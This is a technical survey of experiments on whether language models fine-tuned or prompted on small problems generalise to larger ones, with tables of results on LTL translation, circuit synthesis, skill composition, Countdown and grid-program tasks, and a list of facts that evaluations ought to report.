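In a preliminary experiment that is closer to formal specification, the models learned made-up rules for transforming mathematical expressions. The test used pairs of function types that had not appeared together in training. Prompting was generally better with few examples, while fine-tuning improved as examples were added. Both methods did about as well on new pairs as on familiar ones. Every expression in training and in the test combined two functions, so the result applies to new combinations of functions but not to expressions with more of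 them.

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Models of every size trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits and did poorly on longer ones. A prompted model with 128 billion parameters did much better on a coin-flip version of the problem. Given a few short examples with every step written out, it could continue the pattern for 20 flips.

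The advantage of prompting depended on written steps in the examples, and without them results were poor at every length. On coin flips, a model fine-tuned with solved examples in each prompt beat the untuned prompted model on both short and long problems, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain why other fine-tuned models did worse. On a second task, tracing true-or-false values through a short program, adding examples during fine-tuning made little difference. The models date from 2022, and both tasks involve a chain of steps, whereas a model can translate constraints in any order.

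### Small examples that contain every part

*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) measured two columns of the grid on a task similar to formal specification, in which models had to turn English questions into database queries. A query lists relations that must all hold, such as "X is the spouse of Y", so the number of relations in a query is comparable to the number of constraints in a specification. The largest queries had nine relations.

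The researchers built three versions of the data, in which the training set could include parts of a query with up to 75%, 50% or 25% of its relations (six, four or two of the nine). The test used the largest queries. In the first two columns of results below, the models worked from the question, and the few-shot prompts could include general examples from the training set. In the last two, the input also contained up to ten smaller solved questions that together covered every relation in the answer. The scores are F1, which combines the share of correct results that a query finds with the share of its results that are correct.

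| Largest share of a query in training | Fine-tuned | Few-shot | Fine-tuned, all parts in the input | Few-shot, all parts in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

When the input lacks the parts, the fine-tuned model does much better at 75% and 50%. When the input contains them, the prompted model does better at 75% and 25%. The real results show the same kind of reversal as the invented grid, probably because the database has its own names for relations. A fine-tuned model can learn these names in training, while a prompted model must find them in the input.

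The supplied examples came from the training set, so the same limit applied to them. Even in the easiest version, a question with nine relations came with examples that had at most six. The last two columns therefore correspond to the "small examples" column of the grid. CompoST has no target-size column or ceiling model, so it can't show whether a full-size example would have helped, or how well the models could do after training on the largest queries.

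The table doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning either. All the fine-tuned scores are for GPT-4o-mini, and all but one of the few-shot scores are for Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each score also comes from the best of many configurations, chosen from more than 400 experiments. For the last two columns, fine-tuning and automatic prompt tuning both used medium-sized questions, which were larger than the supplied examples. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 0.99 on these questions to 0.30 on the largest in the hardest version, while the prompted model's fell from 0.89 to 0.51. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have overfitted more, but consider the cause unclear.

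### Examples of unknown size

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) compares its fine-tuned LTL translator with three general models. Each general model received five examples from the translator's training set, chosen to cover different temporal operators. The paper does not state how deep these examples were, which matters because the formulas in its data range in depth from 1 to 22. Five examples picked at random would have about a two-in-three chance of including no formula deeper than 12, whereas the translator trained on roughly 14,000 such formulas.

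The translator produced a formula equivalent to the reference 27.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the prompted models. The training and test sets covered the same range of depths, so this did not test generalisation to depths unseen in training. The paper breaks down syntactic correctness by depth but gives only an overall figure for equivalence, so the translator's lead could come mostly from deep formulas or mostly from shallow ones.

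Fine-tuning alone does not explain the translator's lead either. A simpler network trained on the same data scored 11.2%, below all three prompted general models. The full translator also had a repair module, a decoder that favoured valid syntax, and an intermediate language between English and LTL. The general models had none of these. Without the repair module it scored 24.1%, and without the intermediate language it scored 16.7%, close to Claude's 15.4%. The general models also date from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how current ones would compare.

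### What a tester cannot equalise

Pre-training is the largest remaining difference. The large general model may have read thousands of specifications with ten constraints, and even small amounts of exposure may matter. *Task Contamination* (2023) examined two models built by training LLaMA further. Vicuna's data for this further training included 33 examples of a sentence-inference test, and Vicuna beat LLaMA on that test by 10.6%. Alpaca's data included none, and it beat LLaMA by 3.1%. This is only one test and two models, but it shows why a prompt without examples doesn't guarantee that the task is new to the model.

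A partial remedy is to train every model on the task before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses this approach, called train-before-test, and warns that on reasoning tasks the result can depend heavily on the training set. In a held-out-size test, the tester would fine-tune both models on the same specifications of size 1 to 5. Both would then have seen the format, but the large model would keep whatever it had learned about larger specifications in pre-training.

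Giving two models the same examples doesn't ensure that they work from the same information, because models can also add knowledge that the tester didn't supply. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), frontier models wrote code to edit a small model's weights, using 16 example pairs for each task. They matched fine-tuning on those pairs when they could add more pairs from memory. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-6 Astra lost about 12 points and fell 5 to 7 points below fine-tuning, while Gemini 4 Argon lost about 5 points and stayed within 3 points of it.

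Models also differ in whether they reason before answering. A small model fine-tuned to output only a formula can't work through ten constraints in writing first, while a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers. Equal token limits don't remove this difference, because the small model hasn't learned to use the extra tokens. The tester can run the reasoning model at several limits and report accuracy against tokens used, to show how much of its lead depends on reasoning.

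Tools can do the work that grows with the size of the input. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) gives an example in which a system had to say which of two labels was more common in a file. It answered correctly for the 795-line training file and wrongly for the 6,382-line test file, but it took the same five steps both times because it used a shell command to count. Similarly, a model with a script that splits a specification into single requirements could translate ten constraints while handling only one at a time. That may be the best way to build a translator, but the score measures the whole system rather than the model's own ability to handle larger specifications.

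Repair loops have a similar effect, since they give a model more attempts and information about its mistakes. In the earlier synthesis tests, GPT-5.5 had up to two rounds of feedback and GPT-5 had none, and the sets of problems also differed. The change of model therefore may not explain the whole improvement. If only one model has a repair loop, the tester should also report that model's first-attempt score. The loop must never check an answer against the reference formula, because that would reveal whether the answer is right.

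### What to report

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, six models received the same two examples so that their results would be comparable. An identical prompt is a sensible control when every model depends on prompting. Once one of the models is fine-tuned, readers need to know much more to judge the comparison:

| Fact | Why the reader needs it |
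|---|---|
| Exact version of each model, and parameter count if known | Differences between models can look like differences between methods |
| Number of fine-tuning examples at each size | A cap of 5 means little if nearly all the examples have one constraint |
| Number, sizes and source of the prompt examples, and how the tester chose them | They determine which column of the grid a score belongs to |
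| Sizes used to choose checkpoints, settings and prompt wording | Choosing by target-size scores gives the model target-size information |
| Reasoning and output limits, and tokens used | A model may run out of space on large specifications |
| Tools, syntax constraints, number of attempts and first-attempt score | The score may belong to a system and not to the model alone |
| Accuracy at sizes up to K under the same conditions | Each model needs its own independence baseline |
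| Marking method | Some methods favour answers worded like the reference |
| Cost of training and cost per specification | A ranking by accuracy can reverse under a fixed budget |
| What is unknown about pre-training | It limits any claim that a size is new to the model |

The marking method matters because a fine-tuned model learns the form of the reference formulas, while a prompted model may write a correct answer in a different form. Aruta and colleagues found that the strongest proprietary models were the least reliable judges because they rejected faithful paraphrases of the reference, including some of their own. Such a judge could score the prompted model lower than the fine-tuned one even if its translations were equally good.

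With these facts, a tester can make a claim of the right scope. For the invented grid, the tester could write, "With two size-5 examples in the prompt, the small model fine-tuned on sizes 1 to 5 translated 64% of size-10 specifications correctly, and the large model translated 49%. With two size-10 examples, the small model scored 66% and the large model 81%. We don't know what sizes either model saw in pre-training."

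## Results for formal specifications

Of the seven studies below, only one trains a model on specifications with a single guarantee and tests it on specifications with several. The other six either limit the training examples by a different measure, such as the number of symbols in a formula or the depth of its nesting, and test beyond that limit, or set no limit. None of the studies varies the size of the examples in a prompt, so each covers at most part of the comparison grid described above.

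### Formulas that a solver could not finish

Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, trained small Transformers to read an LTL formula and write a trace that satisfies it. The trace consists of a few opening steps and a loop that repeats forever. Any trace that satisfies the formula counts as correct, even if it differs from the one a solver produced. The models had no pre-training, so the researchers knew every formula the models had seen.

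To make the training data, the researchers joined random patterns from a standard collection of 55, using six atoms. They stopped adding patterns to each formula at a limit of 126 symbols or eight patterns, or when the conventional solver Spot took longer than a second. This produced about 1.7 million formulas, and they used 80% for training. The best model solved 96.8% of the test formulas within these limits.

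They then gave this model 5,704 formulas made from the same patterns, all of which Spot had failed to solve in 60 seconds. These had up to 254 symbols, about twice the training limit, and the model solved 83% of them. Some of the rest may have no solution, since Spot never finished checking. However, the researchers chose the formulas because Spot timed out on them, so some may be no larger than those in training. They also don't report accuracy by the number of patterns.

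Another of their experiments separates the training and test sizes better. The training formulas were random, with at most 35 symbols, and the test formulas had 35 to 50. Accuracy was 98.5% at the trained sizes and 92.2% at the larger ones. In the same experiment with propositional logic, which has no □ or ◇, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 86.1%.

These results depended on how the model labelled positions. A standard Transformer labels each symbol by its place in the text, so the 45th symbol of a long formula gets a label that never occurred in training. Hahn and colleagues instead labelled each symbol by its path from the top of the syntax tree, such as "left, left, right". Many of the paths in a large formula also occur in smaller ones. On the larger propositional formulas, accuracy was 86.1% with path labels and 75.7% with standard labels, although the two methods did equally well at trained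 sizes. A model can therefore fail on large specifications because of how it labels positions, even if it could handle the constraints.

Unfamiliar kinds of formula reduced accuracy much more than unfamiliar sizes did. The researchers generated random formulas with the same atoms and range of sizes as the pattern formulas. A model trained on the random formulas solved 24.7% of the pattern formulas, and one trained on the pattern formulas solved 38.5% of the random ones.

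A small formula could also defeat every model if its constraints interacted. The operator U means "until": φ U ψ requires ψ to become true at some step and φ to be true at every step before that. The researchers joined four such constraints:

- a U (b ∧ c)
- a U (¬b ∧ c)
- a U (b ∧ ¬c)
- a U (¬b ∧ ¬c)

Together, the formula's constraints require a to stay true until all four combinations of b and c have occurred. Most of the models solved a version with two constraints, but none solved this one. One model wrote a trace that included only two of the four combinations. The formula has 27 symbols, and that model had trained on formulas with up to 35, so length does not explain its failure.

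The circuit-writing Transformer by Schmitt and colleagues was trained on specifications with at most ten guarantees. It solved 47.6% of the smart-home specifications that fitted its limits on inputs, outputs and formula size, but only 11.1% of the full smart-home set. These percentages match 10 solved out of 21 and the same 10 out of 90, so the drop may only reflect larger specifications that the model never attempted. The model could only write circuits with five inputs and five outputs, so it would have failed on any specification that needed more, regardless of what it had learned about constraints.

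### Contrastive Neural Model Checking

Krsmanovic and colleagues used the same method of generating specifications to build 295,665 pairs of a specification and a circuit that satisfies it. Their system, Contrastive Neural Model Checking, has two encoders, one for specifications and one for circuits. Each encoder is a network that turns a text into a list of numbers. Training moves the numbers for each circuit closer to those for its own specification and away from those for the other specifications in the same batch. To find a circuit for a new specification, the user ranks the stored circuits by how similar their numbers are to the specification's.

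#### Formula splitting

Each specification in the data has the form

(A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → (G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₘ)

where the As are assumptions about the circuit's surroundings and the Gs are guarantees. Formula splitting replaces it with m smaller specifications, each with all the assumptions and one guarantee:

(A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → Gᵢ

When a specification is split into one smaller specification per guarantee, the original circuit is a correct answer to each, because a circuit that meets all the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold must also meet each one. For example, the circuit that alternates between two clients satisfies the whole two-client arbiter specification, so it also satisfies each of the three guarantees. This turns one training pair into three without running a synthesis tool again. A circuit built for a single guarantee may not satisfy the whole specification, because it may violate the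 other guarantees.

The researchers trained one model on the split specifications and another on the full ones. The second serves as a ceiling, although the two training sets may differ in size because splitting turns one pair into several. The researchers then tested both models on finding circuits for full specifications, with 99 searches among 100 candidates and 20 among 1,000. Each search had exactly one correct circuit.

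The main score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct circuit, so a correct circuit in second place scores 0.5. In the table, CodeBERT is the general-purpose code encoder that both models started from, and the first row shows the average result of a random ordering.

| Model | Mean reciprocal rank, 100 candidates | Correct circuit first | Correct circuit in top 10 | Mean reciprocal rank, 1,000 candidates | Correct circuit in top 100 |
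|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.052 | 1 of 99 | 10 of 99 | 0.007 | 2 of 20 |
| CodeBERT, no further training | 0.051 | 0 of 99 | 11 of 99 | 0.003 | 1 of 20 |
| Trained on single guarantees | 0.172 | 9 of 99 | 33 of 99 | 0.037 | 7 of 20 |
| Trained on full specifications | 0.371 | 27 of 99 | 57 of 99 | 0.211 | 17 of 20 |

#### How far the claim holds

Krsmanovic and colleagues conclude that their models can generalise from simple formulas to complex specifications with several guarantees. The single-guarantee model clearly learned something that applies to the complex specifications, since it did much better than CodeBERT, which was no better than chance. But it fell well short of the ceiling model. With 100 candidates, its improvement over chance in mean reciprocal rank was 38% of the ceiling model's. With 1,000 candidates it was about 15%, though 20 searches are too few for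 a precise figure.

A model could beat chance on this test without combining guarantees. If it used only one guarantee from each specification, it could still rank the circuits that violate that guarantee lower, which would move the correct circuit up. The single-guarantee model could be tested by giving it each guarantee separately and ranking every circuit by its lowest similarity score, so that every input would be of a size the model had trained on. If its test score rose well above 0.172, that would show that the model has difficulty reading several guarantees at once.

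The cap also applied only to the specifications. The training circuits were still the ones the synthesis tool had built for the full specifications, so the alternating arbiter would appear in training with each of its three constraints separately. The model could learn from this which guarantees tend to go together. A stricter test would have the tool build a new circuit for each single guarantee. For the exclusion constraint, that could be a circuit that never grants anything.

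Mislabelled training pairs probably explain some of the shortfall, independently of specification size. Training treats every other specification in a batch as a mismatch for a given circuit, even though the circuit satisfies some of them. The researchers kept the rate of these errors to roughly 4% by choosing batches carefully, but the errors are likely to be more common in the split data because single guarantees are easier to satisfy than full specifications. The researchers attribute the lower scores to both this noise and the change in specifications.

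A second test suggests that unfamiliar specifications account for part of the gap. The model received a circuit and had to find another that satisfied the same specification, so it never read a specification. With 100 candidates, the single-guarantee model scored 0.214 and the ceiling model scored 0.290. The single-guarantee model's improvement over chance was therefore 68% of the ceiling model's, compared with 38% when the models read full specifications.

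The paper doesn't break down the results by number of guarantees, so readers can't tell whether accuracy declines gradually or drops sharply at two. It lists only one random seed. It also doesn't report whether the researchers set aside the test pairs before splitting the data. If they didn't, the single-guarantee model may have seen the test circuits in training.

These models also only rank existing circuits and do not write specifications or circuits themselves. A good ranking does not guarantee that the top circuit complies. The researchers fine-tuned the encoders to give yes-or-no verdicts, but they describe no cap on the number of guarantees in the fine-tuning data.

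### Variety in the training formulas

*Bridging Logic and Learning* (Candussio, Saveri and colleagues, 2025) tested models on formulas with deeper nesting. The formulas were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature. The model receives a formula's meaning as a list of 512 or 1,024 numbers, calculated from how the formula behaves on sample signals, and has to write a formula with the same meaning.

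The researchers made four training sets of 78,000 formulas each. Three contained nesting depths from 2 to 7 in different proportions, and the fourth was a random sample with depths from 2 to 23. On 500 test formulas of depth 8, the models trained on the random sample came slightly closer to the intended meaning than those trained on the other sets. They conclude that more variety in the structure of training formulas helps models generalise to longer formulas.

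This is weak evidence about length, because the random set contained a few formulas of depth 8 and others far deeper. Models trained on it also did best at depths 2 to 7, so their lead at depth 8 may reflect better performance in general. The models trained on the other three sets were tested at most one level past their depth cap. Also, unlike in translation, the input is equally long for every formula, and a model can answer with a shorter formula of nearly the same meaning, as the random-trained model often did.

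Schön and colleagues provide better evidence that variety helps. They held out 249 formulas, each with eight English wordings, from the benchmark by Bayat and colleagues. No training formula had the same arrangement of operators as a test formula, so the split is similar to the type holdout in Lang2LTL. The researchers also generated extra training formulas and made sure none was equivalent to a test formula.

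The translator got 44.1% of the test sentences right when trained on the original 4,680 sentences alone. In the one run whose errors were examined, 96% of the wrong answers had the wrong structure. Adding about 23,500 sentences, some with structures missing from the original data, raised accuracy to 66.3%. The extra data also gave the model more examples and more varied wording, so the new structures may not explain the whole gain.

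The translator fills in the syntax tree one level at a time. In one example, each time a robot is at street 5, it must then avoid parking lot 2 until it gets to house 4. The correct formula is □(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)). The translator chooses □ first, then →, then street_5 and U together, and continues downwards until no gaps remain. It fills each gap using the instruction and the formula so far, so it can build a new structure from choices like those in its training examples. But it can't revise earlier choices, so a mistake near the top affects everything below.

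Five language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data, scored between 40.0% and 52.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.0% and 73.3% with rules and examples in the prompt. Larger fine-tuned models did not reliably score higher. For example, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 47.4%, while the 1.5-billion version scored 52.2%.

Fine-tuning was also unstable. Across the study's three benchmarks, 16 of the 45 runs ended with a validation loss (the error on examples kept out of training) more than twice its lowest value. For those runs, the researchers used the checkpoint with the lowest loss. They also trained every model three times and reported the average. A tester who trained each model once and kept the final checkpoint could mistake an unstable run for a failure to generalise.

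The benchmark with held-out structures does not limit specification size. Another benchmark in the study uses commands for a mine rover that combine up to three requirements in both training and testing. When the test combined types of requirement that had never occurred together in training, a second version of the translator got 99.3% right and the best fine-tuned language model got 93.6%. Their accuracy fell to 95.4% and 83.6% on commands that a language model had reworded. New combinations were therefore not a serious obstacle at familiar sizes, but the experiment did not test how adding a fourth requirement would affect accuracy.

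The translators' design would also hinder a test with many more constraints. The level-by-level version allows no more operators once a formula could exceed 64 symbols, so it could not produce the four-client arbiter as written earlier, which has 65.

### Reasoning models on reactive synthesis

General reasoning models solve much larger specifications than any of the models above, but their training had no cap on specification size. On the 57 families of specifications that *Natural Synthesis* set to the largest size in the synthesis competition, GPT-5.5 solved 41 on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 38, compared with 19 for the best conventional tools. GPT-5.5 also beat those tools on the full competition set, solving 1,392 of 1,586 at the first attempt without feedback. It relied heavily on written reasoning, and solved only 123 with reasoning turned off.

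GPT-5's lower score in the study by Egolf and colleagues is weaker evidence about large specifications than it seems, because only 40 of its 204 failures were readable circuits that the model checker proved wrong. GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 72 of the others and made syntax errors on 51, and the checker ran out of time on 41. (*Natural Synthesis* lists the score as 229 of 1,586, but Egolf and colleagues ran GPT-5 on only 433 specifications.) The score also depended on the output language, and GPT-5 solved only 150 specifications when it had to write circuits in a lower-level format that lists individual logic gates.

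Neither study can show whether a model generalises to more constraints than it has seen, partly because the models' training data is unknown. In *Natural Synthesis*, another reason is that the models read specifications in the compact format described earlier, so the text for 27 clients is hardly longer than the text for three. The models' answers can be equally compact, because the hardware language Verilog lets them describe 27 signals in one line.

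A model can also avoid the growth in size by finding a design that works for any number of clients. When the researchers asked for such designs, GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 36 of the 57 families and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 38 with feedback, nearly as many as when the size was fixed. They could test each design only up to the largest size in the competition, because no general algorithm can check a design at every size. A model that knows a general design for arbiters can solve the ten-client version without working through its 55 constraints. This is useful to an engineer, but the model could still fail on ten constraints with no common pattern.

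Splitting specifications also helps with checking these large answers. *Natural Synthesis* checks the guarantees one at a time and can tell the model which ones failed. Many checks still timed out, so the reported scores may undercount the correct circuits.

To turn this into a held-out-size test, researchers would need to train a model on small specifications with every constraint written out, then test it on larger ones in the same form. Schmitt and colleagues' generator could supply the training data if they lowered its limit from ten guarantees to three. The generator already produces circuits for specifications with four to ten guarantees, so researchers could use those to test the model and to train a ceiling model.

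## Results for instructions, skills and programs

Several experiments outside formal specification train a model on problems with few parts and test it on problems with more. In some, the parts are requirements that one text has to meet all at once, much like the constraints in a specification. In others, the parts are steps that each use the result of the step before. Results on steps are weaker evidence about translating constraints, because a model can translate constraints in any order.

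### Two results from 2024

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) asked models to write a short text on a given topic that showed several language skills at once, drawn from rhetoric, literature, logic and similar fields. A text with k skills could have at most k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence had to show more than one skill. These skills therefore interact more than constraints that a model translates one by one. GPT-4 graded the texts and gave full marks only if a text showed every skill and was coherent, on topic and short enough. The share of texts with full marks is thus a joint accuracy.

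The training data was 13,957 texts written by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills. The table gives the share of full marks for one of the two fine-tuned models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, on skills that the training texts also combined. Each score counts the best of three texts.

| Skills per training text | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 52% | 17% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
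| 1 | 87% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1–2 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 1% | 2% |
| 1–3 | 89% | 51% | 24% | 8% | 3% |

Training on single skills made the model much better at single skills but no better at combining them. Training on combinations of up to three skills helped with four and five, but the scores stayed low, far below the independence baseline, which is 63% at four skills for a model that scores 89% at one. The shortfall begins within the trained sizes. The score drops by between a half and two thirds with each skill after the second, with no distinct change at the trained maximum of three.

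Raising the cap on skills per training text also improved results more than adding data. In a test that drew on all the skills, a model trained on 8,000 texts with up to three skills got full marks on 11% of four-skill texts, compared with 1% for a model trained on about 10,000 texts with at most two. All these figures depend on the grader. When Claude 3 Opus graded the same test, the four-skill score after the full training was 26% instead of 15%, and the untuned model's was 8% instead of 1%. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

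Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) were less hopeful in *Exploring Compositional Generalization of Large Language Models*. They concluded that training on instructions with more parts helped with instructions that had fewer, but not the reverse. Their instructions had one to four parts, such as translating a paragraph and then summarising the translation. They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA on each size and tested every copy on all four. The parts are mostly steps in a sequence, so they resemble constraints less than the language skills do.

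Zhao and colleagues measured improvement over an untuned model, while Yang and colleagues measured the shortfall from a copy trained on the target size, the ceiling model described earlier. On four-step instructions, Yang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter copies trained on one, two, three and four steps scored 20.9, 23.2, 24.0 and 24.2 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with ChatGPT's answers. Training on three steps instead of one closed 94% of the gap to the ceiling, which a researcher using the one-step copy as the baseline could fairly have called a success.

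Zhao's results would also look worse if compared with those of a model trained on texts closer to the target number of skills. In a harder test that left out common skills, adding about 1,000 four-skill texts to the training data raised LLaMA's five-skill score from 3% to 16% when the test used the training skills. Both studies are consistent with the view that training on small examples helps with larger problems and that training on larger examples helps more.

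The scoring also differs. ROUGE-L may miss failures that a score requiring every step would catch, because a model that skips one of four steps can still share many words with the reference answer. The ROUGE-L results also make the claim about smaller instructions doubtful. On two-step instructions, the copy trained on three steps scored 23.3 and the one trained on two steps scored 23.2, which is hardly a difference without error bars.

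### Longer puzzles and deeper programs

More recent work often uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training adjusts the weights to favour those that score well. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, applied it to Countdown, a game in which the player must combine a set of numbers to reach a target, using the four arithmetic operations and each number once. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

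Each extra number in Countdown adds one operation. The operations must together reach one target, so changing one changes what the others must do. Countdown is therefore closer to producing a circuit under interacting constraints than to translating a specification. Unlike both, it has only one requirement to check, so an answer can't be partly right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers and let them write out their reasoning. The results below are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

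| Numbers in the puzzle | Untuned, at least one of 32 attempts correct | Trained, at least one of 32 correct | Trained, average accuracy per attempt | Trained, all 32 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 | 0% | 93% | 82% | 60% |
| 5 | 2% | 68% | 36% | 13% |
| 6 | 1% | 41% | 10% | 0% |

The model learned something that carries over to larger puzzles, but when limited to one answer per puzzle, it was correct 36% of the time with five numbers and 10% with six. Larger models did somewhat better, and the best 7-billion-parameter checkpoints averaged 46% with five numbers and 17% with six.

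Accuracy also depended on the shape of the solution. The expression A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) has one number to the left of its main operator and three to the right, so the model has to write the first ÷ before the longer part that makes it correct. When the smallest model answered with a four-number division of this shape, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 77% when the three numbers were on the left and 88% when there were two on each side. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the need to plan ahead. When they retrained the 3-billion-parameter model to write every operator before both of its operands, the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy expressions mostly disappeared. The evidence is weaker for larger models. At 7 billion parameters, the three figures were 80%, 83% and 91%, and they varied considerably between runs.

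Conjunctions should cause less of this trouble, because writing ∧ after one constraint commits the model to very little about the next one. A long formula inside a single constraint could still cause trouble.

A low cap can also make training fail. Park and colleagues gave a small reward for a correctly formatted answer, and small models sometimes stopped reasoning and earned only that reward. All three runs trained only on three-number puzzles stayed in this state, while all three trained only on four-number puzzles recovered. Someone who tested only the larger puzzles could mistake this training failure for a failure to generalise.

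#### Programs that no shorter program can replace

Ma and Anand (2026) came to a different view of reinforcement learning in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. Their models were given three pairs of coloured grids and had to write a program that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. The programming language has 119 basic operations, such as rotating or recolouring a grid. A program's depth is the number of operations nested inside each other, counting the outermost. The model solved no tasks before the additional training, so any later success had to come from that training.

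Depth only roughly matches the number of constraints. A depth-2 program can contain three operations, because one operation can take the results of two others as input. The operations also depend on one another, so they are steps rather than separate requirements.

Ma and Anand found that the training programs had to be ones that no shallower program could replace. Mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally takes two steps, for example, but a single 180-degree rotation gives the same result. The three grid pairs in the prompt also had to rule out shallower programs. If all three grids are symmetric, nobody can tell whether the program mirrors them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 450 depth-1 examples and 100 depth-2 examples of different quality, then gave it 64 attempts at each new depth-2 task.

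| Depth-2 training programs | Grid pairs chosen to rule out shortcuts | Grid pairs not chosen this way |
|---|---|---|
| No shallower equivalent | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Shallower equivalent exists | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The 18.3% excludes one of the seven training runs, which failed to converge. The average over all seven is 16.4%. With 250 good depth-2 examples instead of 100, the score rose to 33.6%. Partial contamination reduced the score to 3.6%, which Ma and Anand measured when other programs or shallower ones could explain 77% of the training examples.

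Redundant constraints inflate a specification's size in much the same way. They probably do less harm in translation, where the model still has to write out every constraint in the text.

Supervised training on shallow programs generalised only weakly to deeper ones. A model trained on 250 depth-2 examples solved 2.2% of depth-3 tasks. Adding 250 depth-3 examples to a training mixture that stopped at depth 2 raised the depth-4 score from 0.9% to 2.3%, and adding 500 did no better.

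Reinforcement learning did not extend the depth of programs the model could handle either. When the model had already seen 100 depth-2 examples, reinforcement learning raised its depth-2 score by 2.1 points with 64 attempts per task, but with 512 attempts the versions with and without reinforcement learning were level. At depths 3 and 4, the researchers detected no gain from any starting point. When the model had seen only depth-1 programs, reinforcement learning never raised its depth-2 score above 1%.

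#### Why the two results differ

The choice of metric doesn't explain the disagreement. Both teams counted a problem as solved if at least one of many attempts succeeded, and in Countdown the average accuracy per attempt rose as well. The metric does affect what counts as a new ability. Ma and Anand discount a gain that disappears when both models get hundreds of attempts, and Park and colleagues did not make that comparison for larger puzzles. If all five-number puzzles are equally hard, the untuned model's 2% in 32 attempts implies that it would need about 1,800 attempts to match the trained model's 68%. By Ma and Anand's standard, the training may only have made rare successes common, though that is still a very large practical gain.

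The Countdown model also began near zero, at 2% on five-number puzzles, so a low starting score can't be the whole explanation. But that model could already do arithmetic, whereas the grid language was unfamiliar and the 450 depth-1 examples amount to about four for each operation. Ma and Anand suggest that earlier positive results depended on skills from pre-training.

Ma and Anand's reinforcement learning used tasks of depth 1 to 5, so depths 3 and 4 were not held out. It tested whether practice at a depth helps a model that almost never succeeds there, whereas the Countdown experiment tested sizes missing from the training set. At depth 3, the starting model found a correct program within 64 attempts for only about 1% of tasks, so there were almost no successes to reinforce. Scarce rewards may not fully explain why the training failed, because two further runs that gave partial credit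 did not help either.

Reasoning is another possible explanation. The Countdown model could write down an expression, work out its value and try again, and the runs that stopped reasoning were the ones that got stuck. Ma and Anand turned reasoning off, so their model had to produce the whole program directly. Training on artificially generated reasoning changed nothing, but they did not test free reasoning with backtracking.

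Familiar operations and the chance to use trial and error seem the most likely explanation, but no experiment has separated their effects. A team could do so by running Countdown with invented operators, or by repeating the grid experiment with reasoning on and training capped at depth 2. Most pre-trained models have already learned the LTL operators, so specifications in LTL are more like Countdown in this respect, while a company's private notation would be more like the grid language.

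Reinforcement learning may not be essential for models to generalise to larger puzzles. Park and colleagues also trained a model on only correct Countdown answers, without reasoning, and it solved 33% of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts. Adding random wrong attempts to the training answers cut the share solved to 4%. Each figure comes from one run.

### Training on more parts than the test contains

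Of the studies covered here, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tests the requirements most like constraints in a specification. Each prompt sets separate requirements for a written answer, such as a maximum number of sentences, and a short program checks each one. The researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward that added up the constraints met. They compared training sets that differed in the maximum number of constraints per prompt, from one to six.

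Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than stopping at three, even though the prompts in one test had at most three and those in the other, IFBench, had at most two. Because the test prompts had no more constraints than the largest training prompts, this is no evidence that models can handle more constraints than they have seen. It suggests that a developer who needs a model to follow three constraints may gain from training it on prompts with up to six. The benefit may come partly from the extra training, since a prompt with six constraints trains the model on all six.

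Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the numbers inside constraints. For a limit on the number of sentences, one training set used values from 20 to 40 and the test used 1 to 20. Models trained on a range separate from the test range consistently scored lower than models trained on the test range itself. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. Deadlines in a specification are also numbers inside constraints, so they should stay within the range used in training.

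#### Longer and shorter proofs

*Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, 2025) tested generalisation to both longer and shorter chains of premises on the same task, with a ceiling model for each direction. As in the experiment by Bertolazzi and colleagues, the model had to pick out exactly the premises that prove a statement. In another task, it had to find a statement that leads to a contradiction. The researchers withheld either the five longest or the five shortest lengths of "All … are …" chains from training, then tested the model on those lengths.

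| Task and model | Longest chains, trained on all lengths | Longest chains, withheld from training | Shortest chains, trained on all lengths | Shortest chains, withheld from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing premises, T5 | 79% | 80% | 99% | 84% |
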